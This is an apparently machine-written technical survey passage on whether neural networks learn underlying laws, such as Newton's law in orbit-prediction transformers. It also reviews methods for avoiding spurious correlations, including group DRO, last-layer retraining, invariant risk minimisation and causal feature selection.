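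1. Create 100 small datasets, each with 100 inputs. In each dataset, the outputs are a different randomly chosen function of the state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
3. Record what every copy predicts for the same set of other inputs.
4. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs. If the model extrapolates from the state, two inputs with similar states should get similar predictions from every copy, and two inputs with different states should often get different ones.

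The probe only checks whether the copies behave like functions of the state. It doesn't score their predictions as right or wrong, because many functions of the state fit 100 examples. The orbit transformer mostly failed this check. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and its predictions often differed when the states were very similar.

In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on a planet. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the positions in our solar system, and its predictions there were poor. For 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The correct formula is Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². For five random samples of the transformer's predictions, the search returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),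 which does not include distance. When the predictions came from a simple model with access to the true state, the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the simple model had the planets' masses and the transformer did not. A planet's mass has no effect on its orbit in these simulations, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow the same path under different forces, and positions alone don't determine the force. To compensate, Vafa and colleagues included two correct forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which is enough to work out the missing constant. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be worked out from their motion. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

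The samples behind the five formulas all came from one fine-tuned transformer, which computes a single function. Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but it is safer to conclude that its function doesn't follow any simple law closely enough for the search to find it.

### Lattice walks and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two problems with a finite number of states. In the lattice problem, a marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. In the board game Othello, the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board. The networks learned to predict the next move from sequences of moves alone. Each network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time in both problems.

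The probe gives two scores. One measures how consistently a network makes the same prediction for sequences that lead to the same state, and the other how well it separates sequences that lead to different states. A score of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table compares networks that had learned to predict moves ("pretrained") with untrained copies. The LSTM and Mamba-2 are network designs that carry a memory forward from one move to the next.

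| Network | Lattice, same state | Lattice, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

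On the lattice, scores were high with two positions and fell as positions were added. The transformer did worst of the five designs tested, possibly because it can recount all the moves each time, while the others have to keep track of the marker's position in memory.

What the networks learned instead seems to reflect their training task. Different Othello boards can allow the same legal moves, and a network that only has to predict a legal move doesn't need to tell those boards apart. The pretrained transformer scored 0.62 at separating boards with different legal moves but only 0.46 at separating boards with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves.

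The Othello scores are weaker evidence than the orbit results because the probe evidently missed something useful that the transformer had learned about the board. Pretraining lowered the transformer's ability to separate boards, as measured by the probe, but greatly improved its performance on new tasks that depend on the board. For example, its accuracy at judging whether black or white had more pieces rose from 75.4% to 95.6%.

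Vafa and colleagues also claim that networks with better probe scores do better on such tasks. They combine the two scores into a ratio, same-state score / (1 − different-state score), and report correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 on three tasks, leaving out the signs. Correlations recalculated from their published scores are about the same size, but all three are negative, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. This is largely due to one untrained network, which gave different answers to almost everything and so had a ratio of about 23, while no other network's ratio exceeded 5. These correlations therefore don't support the claim.

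The scores also depend on the amount of new data. With 500 fine-tuning examples instead of 100, one of the pretrained transformer's Othello scores fell from 0.70 to 0.58 and the other rose from 0.62 to 0.85. The probe can only test for a state that researchers have already thought of, a limitation that Vafa and colleagues acknowledge.

### A map of space made from tokens

Vafa and colleagues gave the orbit transformer coordinates as tokens rather than numbers. They divided the range from −50 to 50 AU (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun) into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, as if it were a word. Each token has a vector that starts out random, so at first the vectors for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant ones.

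Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that this helps to explain the failure. They examined the trained transformer with a linear probe, which fits a weighted sum of a network's internal values to a known quantity. The best fit from the token vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of about 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, this means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. In the probe's reconstruction, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

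Smaller experiments with sine waves showed how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Making the token vectors longer than about eight entries hardly helped.

Liu and colleagues go a little too far when they call a poor map a "deal breaker". They reason that a network can't compute a force that depends on distance if it can't compute distance. But the transformer's accurate predictions show that its tokens still conveyed precise positions, though not as a simple linear scale, and later layers could in principle have worked out distances from them, as Liu and colleagues partly concede. The poor map probably made Newton's law harder to learn, but they did not confirm this by repeating Vafa and colleagues' force test with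 a better map.

Using the coordinates themselves as inputs avoids the problem, since nearby points then have nearby inputs from the start. This inductive bias is called spatial smoothness. But continuous coordinates let small errors accumulate when a network predicts many steps ahead, because it has to use its own predictions as inputs. Tokens limit this accumulation because every prediction has to be one of a fixed set of values. With continuous coordinates, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

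Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target. The network then learns to recover from slightly wrong inputs, which gives it spatial stability. A moderate amount of noise worked best. With the best settings for each, continuous coordinates beat tokens at every amount of training data, but without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than tokens when data was plentiful. That may be why Vafa and colleagues, who had tried both, chose tokens.

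### Two past positions or a hundred

Smoothness and stability were not enough to produce Newton's law. The outcome also depended on the context length, the number of past positions available to the network at each step. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths on single-planet orbits, then used linear probes to look for the shape and orientation of the ellipse and for the size and direction of the force. The table gives approximate R² values.

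| Past positions | Ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

Between these extremes, a longer context steadily improved the match with the ellipse and worsened the match with the force. Limiting the context builds in temporal locality, the assumption that the next state depends only on the immediate past. Like a relational bottleneck, a short context withholds information that the correct rule doesn't need, so the designer has supplied part of the answer.

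The networks with longer contexts predicted the test orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The Newtonian formula amplifies noise. If each position has an independent error of size σ, then "2 × current − previous" has an error of √5σ, or about 2.2σ, whereas a fit to 100 positions averages much of the error away. Anyone choosing between these networks by their accuracy on ordinary orbits would therefore have chosen the one that fits ellipses. Tanaka and colleagues' less stable model also had better scores on ordinary tests.

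Two positions are enough to predict the next one only because Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, fixing GM at 1. In Vafa and colleagues' original task, the star's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's. From two positions, a network could work out how fast the planet was moving but not how strongly the star pulled on it. It would need at least one more position, so restricting the context to two would not have worked on that task.

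Whether learning ellipses counts as a failure is also debatable. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the work, Liu argues that several models of the world can be equally valid when the data come from a single task. People can predict the path of a ball without knowing Newton's equations. On this view, the way to get a model to learn Newton's law is to train it on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, where fitting a simple curve fails. Liu also warns against strict limits on context, because other tasks, such as generating a consistent video, depend on the distant past.

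### Does a linear probe show that a network uses a quantity?

A successful linear probe shows that a quantity can be read from a network's internal values. It doesn't show that the network uses that quantity to make its predictions. In the orbit networks, there is a simple way for a probe to find the force even if the network never computes it. Rearranging the Newtonian formula gives

acceleration ≈ (next − 2 × current + previous) / Δt².

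The right-hand side is a weighted sum of three positions. If a layer contains the two input positions and the predicted next one, a linear probe can combine them to compute the acceleration, which here is proportional to the force. This probably doesn't fully explain the R² of 0.999, because the approximation is poor when a planet passes close to its star, where the forces are largest. But it means a probe could find some sign of the force in any network that predicts well, including one that fits ellipses.

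A weaker match is just as hard to interpret. With the star's mass fixed, two positions roughly determine the planet's velocity and therefore its whole ellipse. The two-position network had enough information to compute the ellipse, so an R² of 0.9 reflects only how directly the network represents it.

To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change it and observe the effect, as Minegishi and colleagues did when they switched off the relational heads in Gemma-4 26B. For orbits, researchers could alter the internal values along the direction that the probe associates with force and check whether the predicted path bends as it would under Newton's law. Liu and colleagues report no such experiment.

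*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used an intervention of this kind on WAN, a video-generating model. It added noise to each of the model's 30 blocks of layers in turn and measured how much this disturbed the model's response to physically plausible scenes. Adding noise to the early blocks disturbed the response most, but later blocks mattered too. The paper cautions that the blocks where a probe finds physical quantities most easily are not necessarily the ones that most affect the generated video.

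The inductive bias probe avoids part of this problem because it tests the network's behaviour rather than its internal values. However, the probe requires fine-tuning the network first, so a poor result could mean either that the network has not learned the law or that brief fine-tuning did not connect the law to the new task.

### Orbits unlike the training orbits

Liu and colleagues suggest that a network that has learned the force should generalise much further than one that fits ellipses, but they call this speculation. They tested both networks only on orbits like those in training, and no published experiment seems to have since compared the two on unfamiliar orbits.

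The force-based network may not always predict better, but it should after a collision suddenly changes a planet's velocity. It needs only the first two positions after the collision to predict correctly again, while the other network is still fitting an ellipse to positions from the old orbit.

Now suppose the star is twice as massive as the training star. A planet on a circular orbit of the same size moves √2 times as fast as before, but the two-position network computes only half the necessary pull. At that pull, the planet's speed equals the escape velocity, so the network should predict that the planet leaves its star. The actual orbit is still an ellipse, and its shape and timing are visible in the past positions, so a network that fitted ellipses could continue it correctly. A force law with a fixed constant fails when the true constant changes, just as a predictor built on causal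 features can fail when the causal mechanism changes.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Exactness at Inference*, that a network can approximate a law accurately without having learned it. For example, a network with ReLU units can fit x² closely between −3 and 3, but its output continues in a straight line outside that range. At x = 6 it would give about 27 instead of 36. The distances in Liu and colleagues' data run from 0.1 to 3.6, and a force rule fitted within that range could be badly wrong at a distance of 10. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This is too strong if "generalises" means being right most of the time. Tong and Pehlevan's four-unit network is only approximately correct but can still judge most pairs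 of new symbols correctly.

Related experiments do test unfamiliar conditions, though none settles the question. *Why Model Design Still Matters in the Age of Scale* (Keivan, 2026) simulated three bodies attracting one another. A transformer with a million parameters was more than twice as accurate as a graph network with 60,000 on ordinary test trajectories. In another test, the bodies started in a single plane and were moving within it, a condition that had not occurred in training. The forces between them have no component out of that plane, so the bodies must stay in it, but the transformer predicted that they would leave. The evidence is a single example in talk slides, which don't report how the graph network did on this test.

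*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) examines the effect of context length using simple formulas that, applied repeatedly, produce either repeating cycles or chaos. For one formula, a transformer reproduced the correct cycle length in 73.7% of cases with a context of four past states, compared with 24.5% with a context of 255. This difference doesn't clearly support short contexts, because the longer context far exceeded the sequence lengths used in training, and the transformer also did badly with it in familiar conditions. The paper warns against treating the result as a clean test of context length.

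*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up on orbits. They trained transformers on tokenised orbits and added different kinds of physical structure. One version used positions relative to the star. A second also learned to predict how its internal representation of each body changes over time, and a third used the distances and relative motion between bodies. The table gives the error in predicted positions and the drift in angular momentum, which should stay constant along an orbit.

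| Version | Position error (AU²) | Drift in angular momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative positions and change over time | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Relative positions and pairwise geometry | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Both additions made the predicted positions more accurate than relative positions alone did, but the predictions violated a basic law of mechanics more severely. The version with pairwise geometry was the most accurate on ordinary orbits, but the version that learned about change over time did best on very elongated ones. About 1% of the training orbits were at least as elongated, according to the distribution that Christou and colleagues used.

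They also repeated the force test, with 25 correct forces per orbit. The score was the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 for perfect predictions. The version that learned about change over time scored 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the original design. Without further training, these scores fell to 0.41 and 0.27 when the star's mass doubled. The advantage persisted, but doubling the mass is a lenient test because the force points towards the star whatever its mass. Even the score of 0.54 is equivalent to a constant error of 57 degrees. The results come from a single training run of each version.

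In a separate experiment, Christou and colleagues built the equations of motion into the predictor. Their network estimates the position and velocity of a damped pendulum from two images, then calculates its motion from learned functions for energy and friction. The error in acceleration was 0.41 rad/s², compared with 10.12 for a network that predicted the images' features directly. With a longer rod, the errors were 2.74 and 9.91. The network with built-in mechanics was still more accurate, but its error rose almost sevenfold because it was using functions learned for the shorter rod.

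## Do methods that look for stable or causal features work in new domains?

Few prediction problems have a known law that a designer could build into a network, as Christou and colleagues did for the pendulum. A less demanding approach is to look for features whose relationship with the answer stays the same across data sources. Some methods need labels that mark where the spurious feature misleads. Others compare several data sources, called environments or domains, or rely on someone's knowledge of causes. The methods with labels have performed best, though mostly in tests that contain the same groups as the training data in different proportions.

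### Protecting the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues' method for the bird photographs, which minimised the loss of the worst group, has the name group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Let R_G(h) be the average loss of model h on group G, such as waterbirds on land, and π_G the group's share of the data. The two objectives are

- ERM: minimise Σ π_G R_G(h)
- group DRO: minimise the largest R_G(h).

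Suppose 95% of the birds appear on the expected background. A rule that uses only the background misclassifies the other 5%, so its average error is 5% and its worst-group error is 100%. A rule that uses the bird's shape and misclassifies 10% of every group has an error of 10% on both measures. ERM selects the background rule because it has the lower average error, while group DRO selects the shape rule because it has the lower worst-group error.

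The algorithm gives each group a weight that grows while the group's loss is high, then takes an ordinary training step on the weighted losses. A model's loss on new examples from a small group is usually higher than its training loss on that group, so Sagawa and colleagues also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant. The groups in the bird data range from 56 to 3,498 images. With C = 1, the added term is 0.13 for the smallest group and 0.02 for the largest.

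The method needs a group label for every training example, and it protects only the groups on the list. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) that an incomplete list can do harm. ERM has the lowest possible average loss, so with two groups, if a model trained only for the known group does better on that group than ERM, it must do worse than ERM on the other. With more groups, there is always at least one whose omission produces a model that either doesn't improve on ERM or does worse than ERM on the omitted group.

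### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using versions of the bird data (Waterbirds). They trained networks by ERM and measured worst-group accuracy on the usual test images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

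| Training images with the expected background | Usual test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds recognised birds well when the background was removed. It had learned the birds' own features, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

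These networks had first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, and that earlier training may partly explain their results. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pairs of stacked images, with a simple spurious digit on top and a harder core image below. When the digit matched the label in every training example, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new linear classifier trained on their internal features could still classify the core image with high accuracy when it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 99% of examples, the new classifier had high accuracy on all three types of core image.

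The repair follows directly:

1. Train the network by ERM as usual and discard its last layer.
2. Take held-out examples, with the same number from each group.
3. Fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the third step on ten random balanced samples and averaged the weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks.

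| Data | ERM | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Celebrities' hair colour | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Online comments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

(The Waterbirds scores for ERM and group DRO are higher than those in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with weight penalties, which used other training settings.)

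Retraining one layer takes minutes and needs group labels only for the held-out examples, yet it did about as well as group DRO on three of the four benchmarks. So for these datasets, shortcuts come largely from how the network weights its features. Retraining also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%.

Last-layer retraining also has limits. Image networks tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people use shape. When an image's texture and shape suggested different objects, a standard ImageNet network classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. A new last layer can only use the features that the earlier layers produce. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious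 Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

Most datasets have no group labels. One workaround, Just Train Twice, trains a first network, treats the examples it gets wrong as probable minority examples, and gives them more weight when training a second network. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, it reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds.

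The workaround depends on minority examples being the difficult ones, and this varies between datasets. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) ranked training examples by several measures of difficulty and checked how well each ranking picked out the minority. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 100% for a perfect ranking and roughly the minority's share of the data for a random one. Ranking examples by how often a network learned and then forgot them scored 23.9% on Waterbirds, where a random ranking scores 4.7%. On another image dataset it scored 35.9%, only slightly better than the 30.4% for a random ranking. Two other measures based on training clearly beat a random ranking on all five datasets, but distances in a pretrained network's feature space were almost useless on the three more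 realistic ones.

Gourabathina and colleagues point out that many methods described as needing no group information, such as Just Train Twice, still use group labels to choose their settings. When they withheld the labels at that stage too, Just Train Twice could do much worse than ERM on GRACE, a registry of heart patients. Their own method gives more weight to held-out examples whose correct answer the model assigns a low probability, and lets the last layer change only in a few directions. Without any group labels, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. It improved on ERM by 0.9 and 6.1 points on two clinical datasets.

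Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, made the problem harder by giving each method very little data. They used nine versions of five image datasets, including tissue slides from two hospitals and faces with watermarks. In eight of the nine, the network trained from scratch on 800 images, including only eight from each minority group. They set aside another 200 images, including two from each minority group, for choosing settings. They then tried five ways to repair the trained network. The table shows each method's published scores averaged over the nine versions, with correct group labels given to the methods that needed them.

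| Repair | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Retrain the last layer | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Remove the spurious direction from the features | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Penalise sensitivity to that direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Add edited images | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining the last layer on held-out data, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. The poor result for last-layer retraining therefore doesn't contradict Kirichenko and colleagues. The networks had usually memorised the 32 images available for retraining, which left almost no error to learn from. On images of ovarian follicles, where 93 per group were available and the network had not memorised them all, retraining raised the average from 72.5% to 82.7%.

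The winning method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, edits an image just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit has probably altered a spurious feature, and the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. Bender helped invent the method. In the experiment, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert and gave the method information that the others lacked. The method still failed on one version of the tissue slides, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

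Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the group labels by clustering heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the network. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine versions, mostly by drawing the clusters by hand. In one version with watermarked faces, only six of the 30 images assigned to a minority group belonged there. On some of the tissue slides, the clusters reflected a black bar across the image instead of the hospital's colours.

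Choosing the settings was just as difficult. Measured accuracy on a group with two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Some methods scored higher with the inferred labels than with the correct ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute mostly to unreliable selection of settings.

### Invariant risk minimisation

When a dataset comes from several sources, differences between them may reveal which features are stable without anyone naming the spurious one. Suppose that a disease's severity Y depends on a patient's exposure X₁, and that a later test result X₂ depends on the severity:

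- Y = X₁ + noise of variance 1
- X₂ = Y + noise of variance s.

The exposure also has variance 1, and s depends on a clinic's equipment. Within one clinic, the best prediction of Y is (s·X₁ + X₂)/(1 + s). The weights on X₁ and X₂ are 0.5 and 0.5 in a clinic where s = 1, and 0.8 and 0.2 where s = 4. If a predictor uses only X₁, its best weight is 1 in both clinics.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned this observation into a training objective in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. The network consists of a representation Φ and a final layer w, and R_e is its loss in environment e. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) chooses Φ and w to

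minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best possible final layer for Φ in every environment.

The condition is expensive to check, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ·(slope of R_e(wΦ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

The slope measures whether scaling all the predictions up or down would help in that environment. When the two clinics contribute equal amounts of data, ERM learns (5X₁ + 2X₂)/7. Its slope is −0.24 in the first clinic and +0.24 in the second, so larger predictions would help in the first and hurt in the second. These slopes cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the predictor unchanged. IRM squares the slopes before adding them, so they don't cancel. In this example, X₁ is the only useful linear predictor with a slope of zero in both clinics.

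Two environments are enough here because there is only one spurious feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a model with more, where the average of the spurious features for each label differs between environments. With linear representations, IRM is guaranteed to find the stable features only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Otherwise, some combination of spurious features can look perfectly stable.

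For example, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let every feature have independent noise of variance 1. The core feature averages y everywhere. Two spurious features, a and b, have these averages:

| Environment | a | b | a + 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 3y | y | 5y |
| Second training environment | y | 2y | 5y |
| New environment | −3y | y | −y |

The combination a + 2b has an average of 5y and a variance of 5 in both training environments, so it satisfies IRM's condition exactly. IRM adds it to the core feature because it lowers the training loss, and the resulting classifier is right 99.3% of the time in both environments. In the new environment, the core feature and the combination cancel on average, and the classifier is right 50% of the time. The core feature alone would have been right 84.1% of the time in all three environments. Training on the third environment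 as well would have shown that the combination isn't stable, but photographs may have hundreds of spurious dimensions, and a medical study may have only a handful of hospitals to use as environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also construct a non-linear representation that uses only core features near the training data and behaves like ERM elsewhere. Its penalty is almost zero because nearly all the training data lie in the region where it uses only core features, yet it gains nothing over ERM in environments that differ enough from the training ones. The theorem shows that the objective permits such a solution, but doesn't establish that training would find it.

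### DomainBed and later comparisons

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, compared nine methods, including IRM and group DRO, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). The paper introduced DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained on all the domains but one and tested on the one left out. They gave every method 20 random settings and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

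No specialised method had a general advantage over carefully tuned ERM. ERM also beat the best published averages on four of the datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Some of that margin probably came from using a larger network than most earlier work had used on two of these datasets. Network size can't explain the results within DomainBed, though, because it compared the methods under the same conditions.

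Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute much of the earlier confusion to how researchers chose settings. Their coloured-digit dataset, taken from the original work on IRM, shows why the choice matters. In the original version, a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape can predict at most 75% of them. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues reported the following accuracies.

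| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |

A developer with data from only the two training environments would choose ERM, or the IRM settings that most resemble it. Holding out one of these environments wouldn't help, because colour still predicts the label there. The developer could identify the better model only with data from an environment where that correlation no longer holds, and they could also train on that data.

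DomainBed is a weaker test of what IRM was designed to do than its size suggests. According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, only one of its seven datasets, the coloured digits, changes how labels relate to images from one domain to another. In the other six, the images change in style or content, so the methods may have had few harmful correlations to remove.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) cites several later comparisons in which the specialised methods did not consistently beat ERM. Approaches that combine several models, or average the weights from different points in training, improved on ERM by a large margin. In Gourabathina and colleagues' 2026 comparison, IRM had a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% on the heart patients and ERM had 93.3%. That test covered subgroups without group labels, so it is weak evidence of how IRM would do with well-chosen environments.

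### What the training domains have to cover

Vuong and colleagues ask when a model could be optimal in every possible domain. They assume unlimited data from each training domain, and that these domains together include every value of the causal features. They also assume that two inputs can look identical only if their causal features imply the same chances for each label. A model that is optimal in all the training domains is then optimal everywhere if any one of these conditions holds:

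- its representation depends only on the causal features
- the training domains together include every combination of causal and spurious features
- the model remains optimal after every transformation of the inputs that leaves the causal features unchanged.

Nobody can check these conditions with only a few training domains, so methods that seek invariance use penalties to push the model towards meeting one of them. Vuong and colleagues argue that these penalties can remove information the model needs.

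Some methods force the representation to have the same distribution in every domain, so that it cannot reveal where an image came from. This makes errors unavoidable when disease rates differ between domains. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. A classifier using such a representation would predict pneumonia equally often in both hospital systems, so its error rates in the two systems would add up to at least 33 percentage points, the difference between the true rates. The average of the two error rates would be at least 16.5%, even if the scans contained enough information to diagnose every patient correctly.

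Vuong and colleagues connect this to the success of combined models. Different training runs pick up different features, so combining the resulting models makes it less likely that a causal feature is left out.

Because of the second condition, the differences between domains matter as well as their number. Data from ten hospitals with the same scanner and the same mix of patients might rule out no more shortcuts than data from one. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) summarises recent theory showing that more training domains generally help, but a few can be enough if they differ sufficiently from one another. These results assume plenty of data from every domain.

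### Causal features on real data

IRM may fail because it doesn't find the causal features, or because causal features are less useful in new domains than its supporters expect. Nastl and Hardt (2024) separated these possibilities in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* by choosing the causal features by hand.

They used 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several domains. For every task, they selected the features that have a causal influence on the outcome, trained some models on those features alone and others on all the features, and tested both in the training domain and in another one.

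The models with all the features were more accurate than the causal models in both domains on every one of the 16 tasks, and their accuracy fell no more between domains. Methods designed to exploit causal structure did no better than standard models trained on the features Nastl and Hardt selected as causal. Algorithms that infer causes from data either failed to run or chose features that predicted no better than that selection. Some of Nastl and Hardt's causal judgements are open to dispute, but the results held when they allowed for misclassified features.

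The clinic example shows how this can happen. Suppose all the training data come from a clinic where s = 1. The causal predictor, X₁, has a mean squared error of 1, the variance of the noise in Y. The predictor that uses all the features is (X₁ + X₂)/2. Its error is half the difference between the two noise terms, so its mean squared error is (1 + s)/4. The causal predictor therefore has the lower error at a new clinic only if s exceeds 3 there, meaning the variance of the noise in the test result has more than tripled.

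| New clinic | Causal predictor | All features |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| s = 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| s = 3 | 1 | 1 |
| s = 10 | 1 | 2.75 |
| s = 1, test result reversed (X₂ = −Y + noise) | 1 | 3.5 |
| s = 1, every patient's severity higher by 2 | 5 | 1.5 |

In the last row, an unmeasured cause, such as a more dangerous strain, has made everyone sicker. The causal predictor can't account for this cause. The test result X₂ depends on severity, whatever the cause, so the predictor that uses X₂ accounts for half of the difference.

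This kind of shift may be common in Nastl and Hardt's data. If only the noise in X₂ changed between clinics, the causal predictor would lose no accuracy. In the real tasks, the causal models lost at least as much accuracy as the others, so the distribution of the causal features or their relationship with the outcome must also have changed. No survey or hospital record contains every cause of unemployment or disease, and a feature that is not a cause can carry information about the missing ones.

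Training on varied domains further favours using all the features, because ERM already relies less on a feature that is noisy in some of its training data. If s averages s̄ in the training data, ERM gives X₂ a weight of 1/(1 + s̄), and the causal predictor does better only when s in the new domain exceeds 2s̄ + 1. With the two clinics from the IRM example, s̄ is 2.5 and this threshold rises from 3 to 6.

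### The worst shift and the typical one

Defenders of causal prediction can reply that it was meant to protect against the worst shift, not the typical one. If s can grow without limit, any predictor that gives X₂ some weight can have an arbitrarily large error, while the causal predictor's error stays at 1. Nastl and Hardt tested on existing differences between real domains, which may have been mild. A bank whose applicants learn to manipulate a feature, or a hospital about to replace its scanners, might face much larger shifts.

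The reply is sound, but it justifies the causal predictor only if the shift has no limit and the causal relationship stays fixed. If the developer knows that s will never exceed 10, the predictor with the smallest worst-case error gives X₂ a weight of 1/11, and its error is at most 10/11, or about 0.91. In general, for a limit of S, the best weight is 1/(1 + S) and the worst-case error is S/(1 + S), which is always below 1. So when the shift has a known limit, even a cautious developer should keep the unstable feature but give it less weight.

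The Waterbirds results show the same trade-off. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points and lowered average accuracy by about 4. The retrained network would be more accurate overall if birds on the wrong background made up more than about a fifth of the images in use. This estimate assumes that these birds make up 5% of the data behind the averages and that each network's worst-group accuracy applies to all of them.

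## Do larger models and broader training rely less on spurious features?

Developers can train on much broader data instead of removing a spurious feature from a fixed dataset. They hope that a correlation in one source will be absent from the others. The linear classifier from the earlier worked example shows how this could work. Its spurious feature agreed with the label in 95% of cases, and the feature's weight settled near 0.74. Suppose those examples make up a tenth of a larger collection, and the feature agrees with the label only half the time in the rest. The overall agreement is then 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 50% = 54.5%, and the weight settles near 0.05.

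Adding data from other sources helps only if those sources lack the spurious correlation. Pooling sources can also create a spurious correlation, as it did with the X-rays in Zech and colleagues' study. A larger model doesn't replace the need for better data either, since Sagawa and colleagues' larger networks did worse on minority groups.

### CLIP and its training data

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) supported this idea with CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images from the internet with their captions. CLIP can classify a photograph by choosing between captions such as "a photo of a dog". Its best version scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as a standard network trained on ImageNet itself. On sketches of the same categories, CLIP scored about 60% and the standard network about 25%.

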